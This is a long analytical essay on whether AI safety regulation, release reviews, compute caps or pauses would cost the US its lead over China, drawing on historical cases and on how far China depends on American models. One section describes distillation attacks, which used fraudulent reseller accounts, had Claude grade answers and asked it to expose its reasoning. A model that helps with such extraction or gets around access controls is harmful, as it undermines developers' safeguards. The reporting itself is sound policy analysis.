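The essayist Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that cost is the wrong thing to measure. Alexander's calculation works only if safety staff can do their job without affecting anyone else's, and Krishnan says no organisation works like that. He argues that extra coordination slows down trial and error. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in the legal department. He thinks the strain they put on the business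 is far greater than their share of the staff.

He also argues that compliance work may deter the brilliant 22-year-olds the labs want to hire, and that the burden of regulation grows like a ratchet. In his view, sensible first steps in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 2001 created an apparatus that then expanded.

Krishnan is right that money is a poor measure. If a two-week test has to finish before the next step can start, even a company with $25 billion can't avoid the delay by spending more. If this happened with three models in a row, the delay would be six weeks, roughly ten times what Alexander's percentages imply. But we can't tell from the Facebook example how large the friction is, because Krishnan doesn't measure the strain. He also grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

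The argument about talent seems weaker. A commenter on the post said that the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had gone to Anthropic. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the July statement on pacing, and they also seem unlikely to quit over a safety report.

The evidence on whether rules accumulate is mixed. Both state laws shrank on the way to their final form:

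- California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.
- The 2025 version of New York's bill would have banned the release of any model that its developer judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explained. The final law relies on disclosure instead.
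- New York also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

Supporters of AI rules now ask for more, though. In 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws, and by June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, was writing that it was time "to go beyond transparency" to binding regulation.

Krishnan argues that whether safety rules would lose the race depends on five things, including how fast AI takes off and how quickly China can catch up. He notes that four possible values for each would give 1,024 possible futures. In his decision tree, rules that meaningfully slow developers are a disaster if AI improves itself recursively and the race is close, but a 6-month delay might be fine if the US has a durable advantage. He gave little weight to self-improvement without human involvement. Anyone who believes Amodei's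 account of 2026 should give it more weight, and so worry more about small delays than Krishnan did.

### What could settle it

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how SB 53 has affected the speed of AI development. The effect is probably small. According to the law's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly requires what they did anyway. American progress also sped up in the year the law took effect, judging by Epoch AI's index. This makes a large delay unlikely, but progress might have been a few weeks further along without the law.

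The best evidence would come from the companies' own records. The companies must know when each training run ended, when the safety tests ended, and when work on the next model began. Alexander is right about the law if it added a day or two between those dates, and Krishnan is right if it added several weeks. Knowing how often researchers had to wait for decisions they used to make themselves would also help.

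Comparing regulated companies with unregulated ones is hard because the law covers all the leading American developers. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to put inside the companies could collect the dates, and their presence would also test how much oversight slows the companies' work.

### Reviews before release

In the summer of 2026, the federal government came closer to making developers wait. Under a draft executive order, companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks phoned him (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Sacks reportedly passed on the worry that voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement and give China the lead.

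*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days of access to a model before the company gives it to other trusted partners. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the shorter window a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The order says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

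Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for 18 days. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared it for a broad launch 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The White House disputed this, saying it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

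RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that AI restrictions could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win. So far the delays have been short and have affected only the release of AI models.

Uncertainty about what the review requires could cause more delay than the review itself. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised its testing framework in August and had still not published it in September. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A company can prepare for a published test while it is still training a model, but if the test is secret, it may find out about a problem only when the government refuses to clear the model.

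Sacks predicted that queues would form, but whether they do depends on how many people the agency has. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, the agency would have to work on six models at once if each review took 90 days, or two if each took 30 days.

Congress has considered stronger measures. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). They had not agreed on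 who would test the models.

In his own proposal, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. Including automated research matters here because that ability makes a model useful to its developer even if nobody else can use it.

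### A 60-day review, three times

Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model and starts on the next as soon as it finishes the last. A new law then requires a 60-day review of every model before release. The table shows when the company finishes and when it releases each of its next three models.

| | No review | Work continues during review | Work waits for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 finished | 180 | 180 | 180 |
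| Model 1 released | 180 | 240 | 240 |
| Model 2 finished | 360 | 360 | 420 |
| Model 2 released | 360 | 420 | 480 |
| Model 3 finished | 540 | 540 | 660 |
| Model 3 released | 540 | 600 | 720 |

If the company builds its next model during each review, the delays don't accumulate. It finishes the third model on the same day as it would have without the law and releases it 60 days late. If it has to wait for each review to end before starting the next model, it finishes the third model 120 days late and releases it 180 days late.

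Suppose the third model is advanced AI, the US leads by 7 months, and China's pace doesn't change. The US finishes 7 months before China if work continues, but only about 3 months before if work waits. If the US led by 4 months instead, waiting would reduce its lead to almost nothing, and China might release its model first.

A fixed wait slows a company more as development gets faster. If a company takes 180 days to build each model, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 240 days and reduces its speed by a quarter. If AI systems doing the research cut the building time to 60 days, the same wait halves the company's speed. A regulator could shorten the review, but it would also have more to check when progress is faster.

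Many real rules would fall between the two cases. A rule might let a company continue training but forbid it to use the model under review as a research assistant. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days works this way. Such a wait would cause little delay if people still did most of the research, and much more if AI did most of it.

A ban that covers only the release of new models might speed up research for a while, because companies could use some of the chips that would have served customers to build the next model. Over a longer period, they would lose revenue they need to buy more chips. A government that wants to slow progress toward advanced AI therefore has to regulate what companies do internally. If it only wants to protect the public from a dangerous product, it can restrict releases with little effect on the race.

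### Caps and pauses

The delay from a cap on research compute is harder to measure in months, but the estimates behind the pacing proposals allow a rough calculation. The cap in Larsen and Dean's example cuts a company's compute for capability research by a factor of about 3.4. If Parrack's estimate of how much extra compute speeds up research also applies to cuts in compute, the cap would slow research to a little over half speed, and the company would fall about five and a half months behind its old schedule for every year the cap lasted. A 7-month lead over China would run out after about 15 months if China kept its pace. The delay would be shorter if researchers learned to do more with fewer chips, which a cap would give them a strong reason to do.

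A complete one-year pause, followed by two months to restart work, would delay the next model by up to 14 months. The delay could be shorter if the pause stops only large training runs. Companies would keep building data centres and testing ideas on small models, and could later use the extra chips and better methods to make up some of the lost time. If they made up a third of the 14 months, the delay would be a little over 9 months, which is still longer than most estimates of the American lead.

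### China's own rules

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the US does. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says the Chinese government has "veto power" over which AI products citizens can access. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which includes almost any chatbot.

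The service also has to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample have to be acceptable. Developers are also supposed to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, so the controls affect training as well as release.

But the measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it in research while it waits for approval. When Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, only invited users could try it. It opened to everyone at the end of August, after the first approvals. The regulator probably did not cause all of this delay of more than five months. By the end of 2024 China had registered 302 generative AI services, so the process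 did not remain a severe bottleneck.

There is little evidence that these rules slowed the development of Chinese models. The gap with the US on Epoch AI's index was longest in May 2024, when the registration system was less than a year old. But the US had already restricted chip sales to China, and the gap later shrank while the Chinese rules stayed in place. Chinese developers who complain about delays usually blame a shortage of chips.

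The measured American lead of 7 months already reflects any delay that China's rules cause. Citing those rules as a further reason the US has room for extra regulation would count that delay twice. China's rules would alter the forecast only if they changed. If Beijing relaxed its content controls to help its companies compete, the US might lose a little of its lead even if it passed no laws itself.

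### Rules after an accident

Early rules might reduce the total delay if they prevented an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. Alexander thought adding 1% to the cost of training would probably be worthwhile if it halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the choice as between well-considered regulation today and "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation later.

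Suppose there is a 20% chance of an accident that makes the government halt development for 12 months. The expected delay is 2.4 months. A testing law that delays developers by half a month and halves the chance of the accident reduces the expected total to 1.7 months. If the law prevents only one in ten such accidents, the expected total rises to almost 2.7 months, so the law causes more delay than it prevents.

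If the US has a 7-month lead and China's pace doesn't change, the US stays first after the half-month delay but not after the 12-month halt. Even the less effective law reduces the chance of losing the lead from 20% to 18%.

The argument depends on the rules preventing the accident and on the government overreacting if it happens. The events of 2026 only partly support these assumptions. The government took Anthropic's models off the market when a voluntary review process had existed on paper for ten days, so having a process did not stop the government from improvising. Congress had passed no general law on AI development by early December, despite calls for heavier rules after the July attack. An accident that killed people would probably get a stronger response.

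The accident might also involve a Chinese model, or an American one that someone stole and altered, and a US testing law could do little to prevent that. But the US could control how precisely it responded. Without an agency that already knew the models and had the power to suspend one while leaving the others running, the government might halt them all.

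## What happened when rules slowed one country in other technologies

Governments have slowed their own scientists and companies before, and at least once a rival probably came first because of it. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A year earlier the US Army had flown a rocket that could probably have put a satellite in orbit, but the Army had orders not to try. Later American rules on stem cells and medicines, and a European one on personal data, may also have slowed people down, but it is much harder to show that any of them made a country lose its lead.

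### The first satellite

In July 1955 the White House announced that the US would launch a satellite as its contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme (*Statement by James C. Hagerty*, 1955). A committee then chose the Navy's proposal, a new rocket called Vanguard, over an Army plan based on the Redstone missile, because it expected Vanguard to cost less and doubted that the Army's engine was powerful enough.

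The Army went on developing its rocket, the Jupiter-C, to test nose cones for missiles. On its first flight, on 20 September 1956, it climbed 650 miles and travelled more than 3,300, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. With a live fourth stage instead of a dummy, it could have put a small payload into orbit, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, but the Army was under explicit orders not to do so. Time's *SPACE* recounts that General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile agency, had to order his chief rocket designer, Wernher von Braun, to check in person that the fourth stage wasn't live.

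The government had three main reasons for holding the Army back. It didn't want the satellite to take people and rockets away from the missile programme, which had priority. It wanted the first satellite to look like a scientific project rather than a weapon. It also hoped that a peaceful satellite would establish that countries may fly over one another in space, which would later protect American spy satellites. The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) from the week after Sputnik record Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, saying that the US had never made launching first a major objective, but that the Soviets had, and that they had built their satellite programme into their missile programme.

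The order to hold back very likely changed who was first. On 8 November 1957, after Sputnik, the Pentagon gave the Army permission to launch a satellite. The Army put Explorer 1 into orbit 84 days later, on 31 January 1958, with much the same hardware it had in 1956. If the Army could have worked that fast earlier in 1957, permission in early July would have been enough to beat Sputnik. The US was up to 12 months ahead and delayed itself by about 16 months, so it came second by about 4 months.

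The main objection is that an earlier attempt might have failed. The Army had never flown a live fourth stage, and Vanguard's first attempt, in December 1957, exploded. The committee also chose Vanguard partly on a technical judgement that turned out badly, and a government can make that mistake without any rule. But the Army kept offering its rocket as a backup during 1956 and 1957, and officials kept declining. Without the ban, the Army would have had at least three chances, because the Jupiter-C flew again in May and August 1957.

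Coming second mostly hurt US prestige. At the meeting after Sputnik, Christian Herter of the State Department called the first foreign reactions "pretty somber" and expected the US to have more trouble defending its position on disarmament. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, thought Soviet propaganda was making a deep impression, especially in poorer countries. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, pointed out that each side could still annihilate the other, so the basic military situation hadn't changed. The following year, Congress passed laws to create a space agency and fund more science education (DocsTeach, *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957*, 1957).

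Sputnik also established a right the US wanted, to fly over other countries in space, because it flew over almost every country and none protested. Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to *One Small Ball in the Air*.

Officials had some warning of when the Soviets might launch a satellite and of how much prestige was at stake. In late 1956, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could launch one at any time after November 1957, about a month later than they actually did. And in May 1957, at another meeting of the National Security Council (1957), Eisenhower complained about expensive instruments on the American satellites, because national prestige depended on getting one into orbit. But he didn't conclude that the US should use the rocket that was ready.

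### Embryonic stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create new lines or study any created later. The policy did not limit private or state funding. Many scientists feared that the US would fall behind.

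*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect of the 2001 policy by counting citations each year to 16 important early stem cell papers, separating citations by authors in the US from those by authors elsewhere. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, it did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. If the American share of citations fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

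American output was an estimated 35% to 40% below the expected level after the policy. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but only 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Output at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely. Many researchers there could raise private money, and Harvard's new stem cell institute had about $50 million in donations by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.

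Furman and colleagues estimate that American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, although Bush didn't announce the policy until August of that year and papers in this field take six months to a year to appear. That timing is a reason for caution about blaming the policy for the whole shortfall. They acknowledge that uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put funding applications on hold, may have caused some of it. A government might therefore slow research by leaving scientists unsure of what it will allow, even before it makes a rule.

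*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), by contrast, found no significant effect of the policy as a whole on total American output. American authors contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem cell research. Britain came second with 8%.

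The two results conflict less than they seem to, since both groups found that American research lagged at first and then recovered. By Vakili's count, scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the field's first five years, so even a severe drop in those years hardly affects the total for the decade. Furman's method also misses new lines of research that don't build on the 16 early papers. Vakili's count is the better guide to who led the field in 2010, and it shows the US ahead by a wide margin. Furman's estimates are more useful for judging how much a rule can slow a country in the first two or three years, which is about the period that matters in the argument about AI.

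Vakili and colleagues also compared countries by how strict their rules were. Ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, had laws or strong norms against much embryonic stem cell research. They produced 11% of the papers in that field, compared with 28% of the papers on other stem cells in the same period. Germany's shares were 4% and 8%, respectively, and Japan's were 4% and 9%. These countries may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a legal ban does much more lasting damage than a limit on government funding.

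### New medicines

Since 1962, American law has required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before they can sell it. They already had to show that it was safe. Congress passed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe.

The economist Sam Peltzman counted the drugs with new active ingredients that companies introduced before and after the law. His counts, as reproduced in Stanford University teaching material, averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He then used experts' assessments of the drugs to weigh what patients had lost against what they had saved by not buying useless ones. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

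The testing was supposed to keep ineffective drugs off the market. Peltzman concluded that it hadn't reduced the proportion of new drugs that didn't work, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). But the law had two other benefits that a count of new drugs leaves out. It led the FDA to review drugs already on sale and withdraw many that didn't work, and it gave doctors evidence from controlled trials, which they had often lacked.

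The main weakness of a comparison over time is that other things changed too. Thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious everywhere, and chemists may have already found many of the easiest drugs to discover. Britain offers a partial check because the American law didn't apply there. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the two countries in the early 1970s and found that many new drugs reached British patients first, a delay people called the "drug lag". This comparison is better evidence that the American rules caused delay, though it is imperfect because Britain was also tightening its own rules.

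The drug lag changed which country's patients got a medicine first, but it is much weaker evidence about which country's companies invented new drugs. American companies increasingly introduced their new drugs abroad before trying to sell them at home, so an American company's drug could reach London before New York. An American AI model could likewise be released abroad first if a US law held up its release at home.

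For drugs, however, development and release are harder to separate, because companies have to run long trials before they can sell anything. According to the Cato Institute, drug development time rose from a couple of years in the early 1960s to most of a decade by the mid-1970s, and the cost rose at least tenfold. Regulation probably didn't cause all of that. Still, among these cases, the drug law best supports the fear that a testing requirement will grow, because it required companies to prove one more thing and contributed to a process that took several times as long.

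### Apps and European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and that the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had few users. But some of the apps that developers never launched would probably have become popular, so the paper estimated that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

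The researchers had no good control group. The law applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so they couldn't find developers the law didn't affect. When they compared developers by location, 42% of apps from the EU disappeared in the year after the law, as did between 38% and 50% of apps from six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia. Either the law affected foreign developers about as much as European ones, or something else caused apps to disappear everywhere.

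Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google's own policies, rather than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), caused most of the 2018 drop in the number of apps on its store. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it began its first big removal of old and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no similar drop.

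This is a strong objection to blaming the law for the disappearances. It is a weaker objection to blaming the law for the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. So the law probably discouraged new apps, but how much is uncertain.

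Neither explanation implies that the law made Europe fall behind in apps. If the law was responsible, it slowed foreign developers too, as expected from a rule on market access.

### When the order changed

The satellite differed from the other cases in four ways that could explain why a rule changed the order there.

| | Close race | Single milestone | Rule stopped the leading project | Rival worked independently | Order changed |
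|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Stem cells | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| New medicines | Varied by drug | No | Delayed it | No | For patients |
| Apps | No | No | No | No | No sign of it |

One case can't show which of these conditions mattered, or whether all four are necessary, but each has a plausible explanation. In a close race, a short delay is enough to change who finishes first. When the race is to a single milestone, a country can't make up for a bad year by doing well in the next, the way American stem cell researchers did. A rule causes less delay if it leaves the leading project another way to continue, such as private funding. And a rival that works with the leader, or sells in the same market, is likely to be delayed somewhat too.

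AI is close to the satellite case on the first condition. The US leads China by about 4 to 8 months in released models, which is less than the lead the Army's rocket may have given it in 1956. But the satellite delay was unusually long, at about 16 months, and even a one-year pause in AI would probably cause a shorter one.

Whether AI has a single milestone depends on why people care about being first. If the aim is to have the better technology over a decade, AI is more like stem cell research, and a country can recover from a slow start. If the first country to reach advanced AI can use it to stay ahead, AI is more like the race to launch a satellite, and the stakes are higher than in 1957, because Sputnik didn't help the Soviets build their next rocket. Advanced AI would also be harder to recognize than Sputnik. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite, and people agreed on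 what counted as an orbit. Advanced AI has no comparable test, and a company could build it and use it internally for months before anyone outside knew.

Whether the third condition holds depends on the rule. The AI laws now in force are nothing like the order the Army received, but a pause would closely resemble it. A pause might even slow the country more, since the Army's orders left the Navy free to continue Vanguard, while a national pause would stop every American company. The American stem cell policy is a poor guide to what a pause would do, because researchers got around that policy with private money. AI companies already rely on private money, and a pause would restrict what they do with it. The countries that banned much of stem cell research are a closer comparison, and their share of that research was less than half their share of research in related fields.

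AI differs most from the satellite case on the fourth condition. Soviet engineers used their own rockets and didn't need to copy an American satellite. Chinese AI companies have learned from American models and trained on American chips, so an American delay may slow them as well.

The satellite case also shows that being able to restart quickly isn't enough if the decision comes late. The Army needed only 84 days to reach orbit because it had kept its rockets in storage and its engineers together, but the government didn't tell it to go ahead until five weeks after Sputnik.

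## Whether the follower slows down too

Pass-through (s in the arithmetic of a lead) is the share of an American delay that also delays China. It is probably above 0, because Chinese AI companies owe part of their progress to American ones. If it is 1, China loses as much time as the US does, and the American lead stays the same however long the slowdown lasts.

Americans who worry about China often say both that it is about to overtake the US and that its models are copies of American ones. *America First* (summer 2026) points out that these claims are in tension. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation, but it must be partly right, because copying a rival's methods or training on its outputs mainly helps a company catch up, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues.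 Once a company has caught up, though, it needs only one good idea of its own to take the lead.

### Homegrown and American-derived progress

In their post of 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer consider what the gap would look like if talks with Beijing failed and American companies slowed down together anyway. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups:

- Homegrown sources are China's own compute, talent and data.
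- US-derived sources are smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning staff, research help from American models, and purchased reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that score a model's attempts).

They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable.

This division describes the abilities that Chinese models have now, but a forecast depends on the sources of their next year of progress, which could be divided very differently. Chinese engineers would keep what they had already learned from American models, so even if China had borrowed half of its present ability, it might still manage most of the next step alone. But it might also find the next step much harder, because nobody had yet shown that it was possible.

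Benchmark scores can't settle whether the follower slows down too. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, notes that benchmark data alone can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. *America First* suggests measuring what share of each new foreign model derives from public American ones.

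### How distillation works

A developer can imitate a stronger model by sending it many questions, keeping the useful answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer may have spent heavily to learn how to make a model solve such problems, but the imitator needs only the solutions. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters found the project while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, published by AsiaOne (2026).

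The stronger model can also grade answers for use in training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a marking scheme. DeepSeek could use those grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its attempts. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced step-by-step examples for training.

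Distillation works best when the imitator isn't much smaller than the original. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI, which gives these figures, guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a company match a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

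Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, often do worse than the full versions at recalling facts. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. That training could make it better than the model it learned from, but the extra progress would come from its developer's own work.

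### How much of the catching up it explains

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. Anthropic traced the traffic partly through request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access limits too.

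Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the same thing, citing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That brought the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, by SCSP's count. In September three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. It is, and American companies use it on their own models. The officials also said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. Pass-through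 depends on how much the Chinese companies learned, not on whether they broke Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic's own figures give some reason to doubt the official's view. If distillation were the main cause, the companies that used it most would probably have the best models. Yet DeepSeek, which makes some of China's best models, accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges in February's total, against 13 million for MiniMax. Z.ai isn't among the four companies in Anthropic's figures, although JPMorgan's analysts put its GLM-5.3 close to the American frontier. However, Anthropic may have missed some traffic, and 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could improve a model more than millions of careless ones.

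Distillation also can't be the only thing that affects the gap between the best American and Chinese models. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Chinese researchers were openly publishing papers on distilling American models while the gap grew, though it might have grown more without distillation.

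The best evidence that Chinese companies depend on new American models comes from MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic detected while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It probably would not have switched so much traffic if the old model had been nearly as useful.

### Papers, research assistants, staff and spies

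Chinese companies also learn from published research, and from seeing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Copying a method still takes work. A new training run might last three months, and Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The companies wouldn't need so many experiments if American papers contained complete instructions. An American pause on training would cut off this information only gradually, because researchers could go on publishing results from small models.

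Using an American model as a research assistant is different from distilling it. An engineer in Beijing who uses Claude to fix an experiment's code finishes the experiment sooner, even if none of Claude's output is used to train the next Chinese model. Chinese models can do much of this work too, so losing access to Claude would slow the engineer only by as much as Claude is better than those models. That difference in quality will matter more as AI does a larger share of the research.

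So far the movement of staff has probably favoured the US. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for prices, and says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. A long US pause might change that, because some ambitious researchers who could no longer train frontier models in California would presumably consider doing it in Beijing or Hangzhou. If they moved, the pause would speed up China's AI development.

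Spies could defeat either a pause or a limit on releases. If they stole the weights of an unreleased model, keeping it off the market would not have kept it from the follower. A pause would also give them more time to steal a model before a newer one replaced it.

### Pausing training while the models stay on sale

Suppose the US leads by 7 months and pauses training for 12, but leaves its current models on sale. Assume that American companies return to full speed on the day the pause ends and that both countries normally progress equally fast. At first China can still copy American models that are 7 months ahead of its own, so it might keep up its normal speed and draw level after 7 months. For the remaining 5 months it would have nothing more to learn from American models and could go only as fast as its own work allowed.

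If that was half its normal speed, China would end the pause 2.5 months' worth of progress ahead. It would have lost 2.5 months of progress out of 12, so the pass-through over the pause is about 0.21. The formula gives the same result, since 7 − (1 − 0.21) × 12 is about −2.5. Using a pass-through of 0.5 throughout, on the grounds that China gets half its speed from the US, would wrongly put the US a month ahead.

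China might still not reach advanced AI first. After the pause, the US would return to full speed, while China would still be at half speed because it would have nobody ahead of it to copy. The US would pass China 5 months later.

| China's speed with nothing to copy | China's position when the pause ends | Time until the US passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Level with the US | None |
| A quarter of normal | 1.25 months ahead | Under 2 months |
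| Half of normal | 2.5 months ahead | 5 months |
| Three quarters of normal | 3.75 months ahead | 15 months |
| Normal | 5 months ahead | Never |

China reaches advanced AI first only if it gets there before the US overtakes it. If China moves at half speed, advanced AI has to be within about 5 months of normal progress from the models that existed when the pause began. If it is further away, the US still gets there first despite the pause. A pause is therefore most likely to change the order when advanced AI is very close, which is also when people who fear loss of control would most want one.

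The example may overstate China's progress. An imitator gains less from a model as it gets closer to matching it, so China would probably start to slow before it caught up. MiniMax's haste to switch models also suggests this. The pass-through would then be higher from the start.

Whether the follower slows down too matters even more under a slower pace than under a full pause. If a cap held American research to a little over half speed, a 7-month lead would last about 15 months if China didn't slow down, and about 30 if half of the slowdown reached China from the beginning. But such a cap doesn't make copying harder. Parrack wants American companies to keep deploying AI widely while they slow their research, so Chinese companies could still query the best models on sale.

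### Withholding models while training continues

A limit on releases can have the opposite effect. Suppose American companies finish each model on schedule but have to keep it off the market for an extra 6 months. Their own progress isn't delayed, so the original formula shows no change in the lead. It needs one more quantity, w, for the extra months that the follower has to wait for access. What remains of the lead is then

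L + s × w − (1 − s) × d − r

With L = 7, w = 6 and s = 0.5, and no delay or reaction, the lead grows to 10 months. If the lost sales also set American companies back by a month (d = 1), the lead is 9.5 months. As in a pause, the full effect would take time, because China could first finish learning from the models already on sale. The 18 days that Anthropic's models spent off the market in June were far too short for the full effect to appear.

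Anthropic came close to such a limit when it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which would have made the model much harder to distil. Epoch AI lists this kind of restricted access among the things that could stop companies with little compute from keeping up.

But withholding models gives nobody more time for alignment research, because the companies would still be building advanced AI at full speed. The public would also know less about what the companies had.

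A government could combine a limit on releases with a pause. Suppose that, when the 12-month pause begins, the companies' best models are 4 months ahead of anything on sale, and they keep those models private. China is 3 months behind the public models. It catches up with those after 3 months, then makes 4.5 months of progress in the remaining 9 because it moves at half speed. It ends the pause half a month ahead of the US, instead of the 2.5 months it would be ahead without the limit on releases. The companies could still study their private models for safety during the pause, though they would have to guard them well.

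### What China invents, and what Americans borrow

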